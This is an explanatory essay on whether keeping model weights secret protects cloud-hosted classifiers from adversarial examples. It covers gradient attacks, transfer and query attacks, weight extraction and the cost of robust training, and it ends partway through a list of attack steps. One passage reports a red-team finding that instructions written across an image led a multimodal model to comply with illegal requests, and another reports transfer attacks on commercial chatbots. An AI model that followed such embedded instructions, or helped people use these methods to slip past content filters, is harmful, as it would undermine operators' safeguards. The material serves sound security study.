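# Adversarial examples against private, cloud-hosted models: does hiding the weights protect them?

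## Adversarial examples and what an outsider sees of a hosted model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph can change the label an image classifier gives it, even though people notice no difference. Researchers have also made adversarial examples for speech recognisers, malware detectors and chatbots. The strongest methods use the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. But many commercial models are hosted on their operator's servers, where outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs.

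A company might run an image filter this way, blocking user uploads that the filter classifies as violent and keeping the weights secret. People disagree about whether a stranger could still make a picture that gets past the filter but that any person would recognise as violent. Some think that secrecy, together with control over who may send what, makes this a minor worry in practice. Others think the stranger can do without the weights, either by working on another model or by learning enough from the filter's answers. Much of the disagreement is about what the stranger can see and how easily they can replace the missing information.

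### The definition

Write x for the original picture, as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 of them. Let f(x) be the label that the model gives and c(x) the correct one. The attacker looks for an altered picture x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ c(x).

The bars stand for some measure of the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. A common choice for pictures is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single value. A budget of 1/255 then lets the attacker move each colour value by at most one step on the 8-bit scale that digital images often use. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on hidden image classifiers, give this definition and point out that it assumes the change leaves the correct label as it was. The budget is meant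 to keep that assumption true, because with a large enough one the attacker could swap the violent picture for a picture of a cat, and the filter would be right to pass it. The budget is a researchers' convention, and a spammer who is content with a visibly smudged picture has no reason to stay within it.

An attack of this kind is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack must produce a label t that the attacker chose in advance, so the second condition becomes f(x′) = t. The two are equivalent for a filter that can only block or pass. But with a thousand labels, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the classifier mistake one breed of dog for another, so a high untargeted success rate is weak evidence that targeted attacks would succeed.

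### Why the weights make the search easy

To find x′, the attacker has to know whether to raise or lower each of the 150,528 input values. This information is in the gradient, which lists the rate at which the model's score changes as each value rises and the others stay fixed. An attacker with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network, using the same procedure developers use in training.

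The simplest case is a linear filter, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Suppose the filter blocks a picture when s is above zero. The gradient of s is the list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε from each value with a positive weight and adds ε to each value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁. No other change within the budget lowers the score more. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the drop is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9.

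A shift of 5.9 is large compared with typical scores. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and for colour values spread evenly between 0 and 1 the sum is typically within two or three units of b. Suppose that a violent picture scores 3 and that the filter converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The filter then puts the probability of violence at 95%. Changing each colour value by at most one step in 255 lowers the score to −2.9 and the probability to about 5%.

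Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why adversarial examples exist. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. If a coin toss decides the direction of each push, the pushes mostly cancel, and the score in the example above typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than under the adversarial change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same difference in trained models, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right 51% of the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but it was never right under adversarial changes with a small fraction of that magnitude. The weights show an attacker which direction to push each pixel, and an operator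 who hides the weights is protecting that information.

The arithmetic flatters the attacker somewhat. The weight of 0.01 is an illustrative figure, values already at 0 or 1 have nowhere further to go, and a deep network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are close enough to linear for the trick to work anyway, and tested it with what they named the fast gradient sign method:

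x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, which measures how badly the output fits the correct label y; θ is the weights; and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One such step, with a budget of 0.25, made a network misclassify 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits. That budget is about sixty times the one in the linear example, because the digit pictures have only 784 pixels and each pixel has to change more, but people can still read the digits. Later methods such as projected gradient descent take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and bring the picture back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

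An attacker also benefits from pushing an input well past the decision boundary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, observe that an input which only just crosses the boundary stops working as soon as the operator adjusts the threshold a little. They therefore have the attacker drive the score as far as the budget allows. This matters for a hosted model because the operator can change the threshold, or the whole model, without telling anyone.

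### What an outsider can see

A threat model states what security researchers assume about an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Biggio and colleagues divide theirs into goal, knowledge and capability. Capability depends heavily on the kind of input. In their example, someone disguising a malicious PDF file can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, whereas someone altering a picture can change any pixel.

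Researchers usually classify attacks by what the attacker knows, as white-box or black-box. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the weights and can at most send inputs and see outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds a grey-box category for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. These labels are coarse. "Black-box" covers both a service that reports its confidence to sixteen decimal places and one that reports nothing, and an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

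An outsider has the most access when they have the model itself, which is called white-box access. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, class systems with public source code as open, such as the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. Hosted models never give outsiders this much, so white-box access is mainly useful here as a comparison for more limited kinds of access.

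Some hosted services return a score for every class. OpenAI, for example, runs a moderation filter that other companies can put in front of their own products. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide shows a sample answer for a frame from a war film, with an overall flag, then a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, six of which apply to images. The score for violence is 0.8599265510337075. With that much precision, an attacker can detect an alteration that lowers the score by only a millionth, and can compare two candidate pictures even when the filter blocks both. The filter is free to use, within a rate limit, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

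Such a filter can give different people different levels of access. The website that uses it receives the scores, while a user whose upload fails may learn only that it failed. But a user who guesses which filter the website uses could get the scores too by opening a developer account. A company that trains its own filter and offers it to nobody else does not have this problem.

Other services return only the highest-scoring labels. Amazon's image moderation omits labels with confidence below 50% unless the caller sets a different threshold, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel* reference page. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that Google Cloud Vision, a general image-labelling service, returned at most ten labels per picture, with confidence scores that did not add up to one, and that Google had published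 no list of the possible labels. Targeted attacks are harder under these conditions because the label the attacker wants is normally missing from the response, so they cannot tell whether they are getting closer to it. Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely arrangement for deployed classifiers, but found only one attack in the literature designed for it. Laboratory results based on full scores, or on labels without scores, are therefore only a rough guide to attacks on many commercial services.

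With label-only access, the attacker sees no scores. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of Google Photos, which tags a user's pictures without showing any numbers. A face-recognition service that answers only "match" or "no match" reveals even less. Most small alterations don't change the answer, so the attacker learns something only when the label flips. Google's filter for explicit images comes close to label-only access. According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* page, it rates each picture in five categories, including adult, violence and racy, using one of five verbal ratings from "VERY_UNLIKELY" to "VERY_LIKELY". An attacker can see when a picture moves from one rating to the next, but can't see smaller changes.

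The last group consists of systems whose feedback arrives late, mixed with other things, or not at all. Apruzzese and colleagues call these systems invisible and give Facebook's spam defences as an example. Several layers of checks examine the account, its behaviour and the content of a post. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer caught them, and the same post may draw different responses on different occasions. A program that screens incoming files for malware on a victim's machine can be worse for the attacker, who sends one file and may never learn what happened to it.

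Deployments also differ in how many answers an attacker can get, regardless of how much each answer reveals. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries to its nudity filter after the first 2,500, so an attack that needed a million queries would have cost about $2,400. By contrast, a vendor may install a model on the customer's own hardware inside a secure enclave, an encrypted area of the processor that hides the weights from the machine's owner. The owner can still send as many queries as the hardware will process.

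Suya and colleagues also consider what data the attacker has. An attacker with images similar to the target model's training data is in a much better position than one with only unrelated images. Most commercial services keep their training data as secret as their weights, but an attacker can usually collect roughly similar data from the internet.

### Two routes without the weights

An outsider who lacks the target model's gradient can instead use another model or the target's own answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model that they hold in full, perhaps one downloaded from the internet or trained on the service's answers. They use those gradients to build an adversarial example, then send it to the target in the hope that it fools that model too. A single submission may be enough, so the attack can work without feedback, and cutting off queries does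 nothing against a pure transfer attack. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target a long series of slightly different pictures and uses the answers to decide what to try next, in some versions by estimating the gradient. This requires the service to keep answering but needs no surrogate, so a model that resembles no public one may still be vulnerable. Attackers can also combine the two methods, using a surrogate to find a good starting point for the queries or using the answers to improve the surrogate.

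### Where the question came from

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning, and NIST mentions work from 2004 on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for pictures they had altered to fool image-recognition networks. Their method used the network's loss function to search for the smallest change r that would give a picture x any chosen label while keeping x + r a valid image. They got a row of quite different pictures labelled as ostriches. Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors. The fast gradient sign method, introduced in 2014, also uses the weights.

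Not all of this early work assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who lacks the trained classifier but knows its type and the features it uses, and who can gather similar data and train a substitute. Szegedy and colleagues found that some of their examples fooled other networks, including ones trained on separate data. Still, these attackers knew a good deal more than a customer of a cloud service does. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) wrote that existing attacks needed either the model's internals or its training data, and they asked what an attacker could do to a remotely hosted model using only the labels it returned.

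Some read the same gap more sceptically. If the attacks depend on information that closed services do not give out, they may occur mostly in the laboratory. This scepticism has persisted even though research on black-box attacks has grown a great deal since. Apruzzese and colleagues noted in 2022 that most attackers cannot directly observe the models in production systems and sometimes cannot reach them at all. They also noted that the people responsible for those systems still treated adversarial examples as a low priority.

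## The case that adversarial examples are a minor risk for hosted models

Sceptics accept that adversarial attacks work in the laboratory, but doubt that the operator of a hosted model should spend much on resisting them. Ian Goodfellow, who helped devise the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote a leading sceptical paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018). The sceptics' case has four premises. An outsider cannot see the model. The model is only one part of the system that the outsider has to get past. Anyone who wants to do harm usually has an easier way. And a model that resists adversarial examples costs more to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

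### The attacker cannot see the model

Apruzzese and colleagues sort machine-learning systems by what their users can know and do. Besides the open and invisible systems mentioned earlier, they describe closed systems, which are proprietary. Users can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the code or components. Some closed systems, such as Google Translate, are free for anyone to use, while others, such as Clarifai's image recognition, charge a fee or cap the number of queries. In an invisible system, only privileged users such as administrators have any control, and everyone else only experiences the effects. For example, an employee whose connection slows down may not know whether the company's network software caused it, when it acted, why, or what it changed.

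The same model can be closed to one person and invisible to another. The moderation filter described earlier, for example, is closed to the website and invisible to the website's users. Secrecy prevents both groups from using the model's gradients directly. But a closed system still returns outputs that a query attack can use, so the sceptics' first premise is much stronger for invisible systems.

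Not knowing the target's training data can also hurt an attacker who works on a surrogate model and never queries the target. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, object that most transfer experiments train the surrogate and the target on the same data with the same labels. Companies often discuss what type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. They therefore trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied how many classes and training images the two shared. On Mini-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack lowered the target's accuracy by 35 points in one of the combinations more favourable to the attacker. When the two models shared few classes, the results also varied a lot from run to run, so an attacker with a single chance could not predict how well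 the attack would work.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites the study by Richards and colleagues as evidence that attacks computed on a surrogate model succeed at most 33% of the time, against 100% with white-box access. That is a real handicap, but a spammer could tolerate it, because if three different pictures each had an independent one-in-three chance, at least one would get through about 70% of the time. Richards and colleagues also made the attack more predictable by hiding randomly chosen classes of the surrogate while computing the change to the picture, so that the attack does not depend on classes the target might lack.

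### The model is one part of a larger system

Many experiments assume that one classifier looks at a picture and reports whether it will block it. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how far Facebook's defences against spam differ from that. In their example, someone wants to post a pornographic picture with a link that people will click on. The post has to get past four layers:

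1. Automation. Facebook first tries to detect whether a script or bot is behind the action. This layer covers reading as well as posting, and it blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
2. Access. Posting requires an account, and most malicious activity comes from fake or compromised ones. This layer checks whether whoever is posting obtained the account or access token legitimately.
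3. Activity. Spammers behave differently from ordinary users. They connect to other people in unusual patterns, perform an unusual mix of actions, or act too fast.
4. Application. Only here do classifiers examine the content itself for things like nudity and hate speech. If the earlier layers work, most of what remains is small in scale and comes from real users.

Another component then chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a test that is hard for bots, or wait. The layers also share information. For example, if the access layer flags an account as suspicious with low confidence, the activity layer may allow that account fewer actions per hour.

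This is why a spammer cannot tell which layer blocked a post. The cause may have been the picture, the age of the account, or the speed of posting. Suppose, for illustration, that the other layers block 80% of what a new account posts, whatever the picture. A picture that the content classifier rejects never appears, but one it would accept also fails to appear four times out of five. Each failure therefore raises the odds that the classifier rejects the picture by a factor of only 1.25. The attacker needs five posts on average to see one success from a picture that already works, and each failed post may make the account look more suspicious.

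The argument is strongest for attackers who need to post in volume, such as spammers. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that a single spam post earns almost nothing, because hardly anyone buys the fake sunglasses it advertises. Spammers therefore have to post quickly and widely, which makes them stand out. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that someone who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but they expect few spammers to make that effort.

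Some people, though, want only one picture to get through. Gilmer and colleagues mention a harasser who posts compromising images of a particular person. If the harasser posts by hand from a genuine account, the first three layers have little to detect, and the defence depends mostly on the content classifier. A transfer attack suits this harasser well because it needs no test posts.

Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how much each layer catches. Some large systems also have parts with no backup. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that the security of Gmail's malware classifier depends in part on a single neural network that transferred examples can fool.

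### Cheaper ways to the same end

Gilmer and colleagues asked what a determined attacker would do in the scenarios that researchers use to justify work on adversarial examples. In a common one, somebody adds subtle marks to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. In another, an intruder wears specially made glasses to pass as an authorised person at a checkpoint with face recognition. If there is also a guard, a good prosthetic disguise would be a better choice, since it would fool the guard too. Raff and colleagues add that someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could get the same result with much less effort by altering the patient's record.

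The attackers in these examples don't need to fool a model, and others fool one with crude changes. People who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright detectors by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody would notice. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and found blurred and stretched logos, but no clear sign of gradient methods.

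Such cases are good evidence that tiny perturbations and gradients matter less than the research literature suggests, but they do little to show that a hosted classifier is safe. A cropped video that gets past the detector is still an adversarial example in the broad sense that Gilmer and colleagues themselves adopt, because somebody altered it on purpose to make a model give the wrong answer. The image filter's operator has the same problem whether the uploader found the alteration by computing gradients or by trial and error.

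Microsoft's experience also offers evidence for both sides. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the company's internal team learned from attacking its products. Simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Gradient methods took a lot of computing and typically needed full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. But the team also found an attack that needed only the ability to send inputs. In that test, a model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused illegal requests in the text but often complied when the team wrote malicious instructions across the picture.

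Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a Twitter exchange from July 2022 in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale trait in common, not computing an adversarial example. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if somebody used them at scale. The researcher Battista Biggio replied that the work still makes things harder for attackers, and that his group had never tried to beat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos worries about attacks at scale, whereas the attackers in research papers tend to be subtle.

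### What a robust model costs

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the current model at each training step and trains it on the resulting examples with their correct labels. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each ordinary pass through the network requires ten extra ones, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. Raff and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much, and point out that a company that retrains every quarter needs this extra computing every quarter. Their estimate seems high as a general rule, since Richards and colleagues, for example, used a less demanding version with a single gradient step. But the computing required still limits adversarial training on large datasets, according to *Generalist++* (2025).

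Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered inputs. Raff and colleagues explain that ordinary models use weak patterns that help with prediction but that an attacker can exploit, and a robust model has to do without them. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate on unaltered inputs by an average of 3.5 percentage points in the mildest of four settings and 17.5 in the worst. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, the average loss was 8.5 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and these robust models were still right only 47% of the time under attack.

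The newest models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, and making a model robust may now reduce its performance less. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests a new training method on two models that recognise where a photograph was taken. The most robust versions lost 4.6 and 4.7 points. Plain adversarial training produced more robust versions only when they lost 14.3 and 13.0 points.

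Paying for adversarial training also may not protect a model against outside attackers. Richards and colleagues tried adversarial training on both the surrogate and the target. When the two models shared few classes, the training lowered the target's accuracy under attack by as much as 5.9 points.

### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust version gives up, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error on an attacker's input costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Attacks on the robust model achieve nothing, so it errs on an attacker's input exactly as often as on any other. The expected cost per input is then

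ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

The two models cost the same when

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is what the operator saves because attacks stop working, and the right side is the cost of the extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this becomes pA − pz = z − pz, or

z = pA.

So with equal costs, a robust model is worth having only if it gives up less accuracy than pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the limit is 0.95 points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues get the same figures. Their general equation, pcₐz + cₙ = p(cₐA + cₙz), seems to be missing a factor of z after cₙ. As printed, it would require pA = 1 when the costs are equal, meaning that the model is perfect and every input is an attack. Their conclusion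 follows from the corrected equation.

With equal costs the sceptics win easily, since even the smallest average loss in Bunzel's comparison is more than three times the limit. But Raff and colleagues themselves call equal costs unrealistic. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. They say that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, without working out what follows. The calculation below is not theirs, though it starts from their two expressions. Write r for cₐ/cₙ, the cost of an adversarial error divided by that of an ordinary one. The break-even loss is then

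z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

With r = 100 and the other numbers as before, z is 0.95/1.99, or about 0.48. The robust model could lose about 48 percentage points of accuracy, leaving it wrong more often than right, before it became the worse choice. The table gives the largest tolerable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
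|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

Unless attacks are both common and very damaging, the limit is close to rpA, so a tenfold rise in r offsets a tenfold fall in p. An operator who doesn't know either number to within a factor of ten can't tell whether a loss of 8.5 points, the ImageNet average, is worth accepting.

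The assumption that a robust model stops every attack also favours robustness. In Bunzel's ImageNet averages, robust models lose 8.5 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and classify 47% of attacked inputs correctly. With those figures and one attack in 100 inputs, r has to be about 18 before the robust model is the better choice, compared with about 10 under the original assumption. The 47% comes from white-box tests, so a hosted robust model would probably do better. But the ordinary model would probably do better too, because attacks made without access to the weights do not always succeed.

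The value of r also depends on whose losses count. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a security company whose detector misses a piece of ransomware. The customer may have to pay the ransom, while the company loses little because its contract or insurance protects it. A robust model could therefore be a bad investment for the company that would have to build it, even if it would be a good one for the company and customer combined.

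Including the cost of training makes the test harder for the robust model to pass. If D is the extra training cost per prediction and both kinds of error cost c, the robust model breaks even when c = D/(pA − z). Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks (p = 0.01), the ordinary model is 95% accurate (A = 0.95), and the robust model gives up half a point of accuracy (z = 0.005). The robust model then saves 0.0045 errors per prediction. At a dollar per error, it takes about 22 million predictions to recover an extra $100,000 in training costs. If z exceeds pA, the robust model makes more errors than the ordinary one and never recovers its extra training cost.

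Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model. The better support for this is that they expect p to be small for an average company. Another of their reasons contradicts their own formula. They write that robustness brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate, and that a robust version of such a model would be too poor to use. In the formula, however, the tolerable loss rises with A, since a more accurate model has more correct answers for an attacker to spoil.

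### Which attacks to plan for

Raff and colleagues rate three kinds of attack according to what the attacker knows, to show where p might be large enough to matter. They call the use of adversarial examples evasion. Poisoning means tampering with training data, and inversion means using a model's behaviour or parameters to recover its training data or copy the model.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
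|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic, low probability | Realistic, medium probability | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |

"Impractical" attacks require so much information that the attacker would do better to try something else, "unrealistic" ones are unlikely unless the victim is negligent, and "solvable" ones have good remedies that don't change the model. Raff and colleagues based these ratings on their judgement about an average company, not on measured attack rates. Even so, these sceptics rate evasion as the one realistic threat to a model that outsiders can only query. They define a realistic attack as one against which a robust model would be an important defence, yet they suggest that many companies should put off building one.

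Their alternative is to reduce p by changing the system around the model. An operator can require a credit card or a cryptographic key before accepting inputs, so that signing up is more trouble or risk than the attack is worth. Hand-written rules can back up the model's decisions. Staff can watch for customers whose behaviour doesn't fit, such as a translation-service user who seems to live in France but tests many language pairs, none including French. At r = 100, cutting attacks from one input in 100 to one in 1,000 lowers the tolerable accuracy loss from 48 points to under 9, which can be enough to make the ordinary model the better choice. However, sign-up barriers do little for a website that lets anyone upload pictures, because the site sends strangers' uploads to the filter under its own account.

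Raff and colleagues also recommend that every operator audit a random sample of predictions by carefully relabelling the inputs. If reviewers check 3,000 random inputs and find no attack, the operator can be about 95% confident that p, the share of inputs that are attacks, is below 0.1%. Reviewers don't have to see the faint perturbation if they notice that the model has passed a violent picture. But detecting rare attacks takes large samples, and an audit that finds none doesn't show how much harm a single successful attack would do.

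Another of their measures is to retrain often, perhaps quarterly, so that an attack stops working soon after somebody builds it. They cite Richards and colleagues as evidence that such changes can greatly reduce an attacker's success. This evidence is indirect, because Richards and colleagues compared separately trained models whose data and classes often differed, whereas a company that retrains usually keeps most of its old data and all of its classes. On two of their larger datasets, attacks succeeded more often the more training data the two models shared, so many attacks might well survive a routine update.

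Raff and colleagues still want some organizations to use robust models. They name governments, which face other states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once, and banks, where a successful attack can bring in a lot of money. They also include companies whose models other firms build into their products, since one compromised model could affect all of those firms. Other companies should at least include robustness in their long-term plans, because as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. Robustness also matters more after a security breach, because an intruder who copies a hosted model's weights can immediately use white-box attacks against it, even though the model still runs on its operator's servers.

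## The case that hiding the weights does not protect a model

Other researchers think that outsiders can fool a hosted model without breaking into its operator's servers. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) warns that keeping a model in the cloud can give "a (false) sense of security". Their argument starts from a rule in cryptography about what a designer may rely on keeping secret. It adds that models trained for similar tasks share weaknesses, that every answer reveals something about the model, that an example that works once can work again, and that an attacker can steal the weights or build a good enough replacement.

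### Are the weights a key?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that anyone who proposes a defence should assume attackers know how it works. A developer may still keep a small amount of information secret, like a cryptographic key, but only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot learn anything about it by querying the system.

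A model's weights are a poor substitute for an encryption key. The operator of a hosted model could argue that they play the same role, so the architecture and training method can be public as long as the weights stay hidden. But a bank can generate a new encryption key in a fraction of a second, whereas new weights require another training run, and the old adversarial examples may well fool the new model. A service's answers also depend on its weights, so the answers reveal something about the weights. And the gradients of one image classifier often help to fool another, while an encryption key is useless for reading messages encrypted with a different key.

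*Sitatapatra* (2019) describes what a real key for a neural network might look like. Its developers built secret mathematical functions into image classifiers so that adversarial examples made for a classifier with one key would not work on a classifier with another. A camera maker could then give each bank its own key. But according to the paper, someone who can observe a system's inputs and outputs can still make adversarial examples for it. So even a replaceable key does little against query attacks, though it helps against transfer attacks.

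Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't imply that secrecy is worthless. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which favours openness, accepts that hiding how an already well-built system works may make its flaws harder to find. Gilmer and colleagues quote earlier advice that designers should assume little can stay secret, but that an analysis will be too pessimistic if it assumes the attacker knows more than is realistic. People who encrypt messages can choose a method that stays secure when everyone knows it. Nobody sells an image classifier like that, so an operator who gave up secrecy on principle would have nothing equally good to replace it with.

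### Shared weaknesses

Attackers can often fool some current models without querying them while making the adversarial examples. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports attacks on commercial models that accept both pictures and text. When the researchers used the open model Qwen3-VL to guide the attack and sent the target nothing until the examples were finished, they fooled GPT-5 93% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%. When they used the target's own responses as guidance, the rates were 97%, 85% and 70%, only four to six points higher.

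The main objection is that similar models don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues point to an earlier attack that used several public models as surrogates for Clarifai's image recognition service, in which only 18% of the targeted examples worked. Transfer is even harder when the service uses unusual categories, though an attacker who can query it could train a surrogate on those categories.

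### What the answers give away

An attacker can recover every weight of the linear filter described earlier if the service reports the probability p of violence to many decimal places. The attacker first computes each picture's score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)). An all-black picture has every value at zero, so its score is b. A picture with one value set to 1 and the rest at zero scores b + wᵢ, so subtracting b gives the weight wᵢ. Recovering the entire model takes 150,529 queries, which would cost about $355 at the price Clarifai charged in 2018.

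An attacker can copy a model hosted on a real service by querying it, if the model is simple enough. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports copies of models hosted by BigML and Amazon that matched the originals on every input tested. The most successful attacks used the detailed scores that the services returned.

Deep networks are harder to copy exactly. Many consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. A plot of such a network's score against its inputs has flat pieces joined at creases, each where one unit switches on or off. The position and angle of the crease depend on that unit's weights. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure the slope of the pieces, but can trace the boundary between two labels, which bends wherever it crosses a crease. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic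 Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), an attacker can use these bends to recover all the weights, with a number of queries and an amount of computing that grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the claim that this kind of extraction takes polynomial time. Some units are almost always on, so the attacker rarely finds the inputs where they switch off, and the search gets exponentially harder in deeper networks. A single such unit can stop the attack. The paper proposes recovering the missing weights from deeper layers instead.

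Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to carry out the whole attack on deep networks trained on real data, using only labels. An attacker can work out a unit's weights from the bends only up to a sign, because the bends don't show on which side of the crease the unit is active. Earlier work found the sign by walking along the boundary from between 100 and 1,000 different starting points. Ito and colleagues calculate it from bends the attacker has already found, usually without further queries. Their copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

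But the networks in that experiment had only four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, with at most about 14,000 weights in total. The attacker also knew the architecture and could send any real numbers as input to a model that calculated with high precision. A service that accepts ordinary pictures allows only 256 values per colour, which makes it much harder to locate a crease exactly. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the need to know the architecture in advance for small convolutional networks, the usual type for image recognition. Its attack recovered the architecture of every network tested with only a few extra queries.

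In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted one complete layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage language models for under $20, and estimated that the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer isn't enough to compute the gradient of the whole model. These results show that weights are not a good secret, but no one can yet recover a large classifier's exact weights from its answers.

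### Using an example again

Even an expensive search may be worthwhile if an attacker can reuse the result. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) describes phrases that disrupt the translation of almost any text. When the researchers added the German word "Siehe" seven times to their inputs, the output of the commercial translator Systran had almost nothing in common with its previous translations. Another phrase made Bing drop both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 inputs. Once such a phrase is published, anyone can use it without knowing anything about machine learning.

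Gilmer and colleagues argue that a model which makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a passage of the same paper. He thinks it matters more whether mistakes are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

But operators can learn from repeated attacks too. Gilmer and colleagues observe that if the attacker has to move first, the operator can collect the attacker's inputs and train a new model on them. A website can also ban the attacker's account. So a spammer who reuses an attack has an advantage only until the operator notices.

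### The experiment that founded this position

An attacker doesn't need the original weights if a rough copy shows which way to push each pixel. Papernot and colleagues tested this in 2016, in a paper formally published in 2017. Their attacker sees only labels, knows neither the architecture nor the weights, and has no large collection of labelled data. The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each handwritten digit.
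2. Send the pictures to the service and record its labels.
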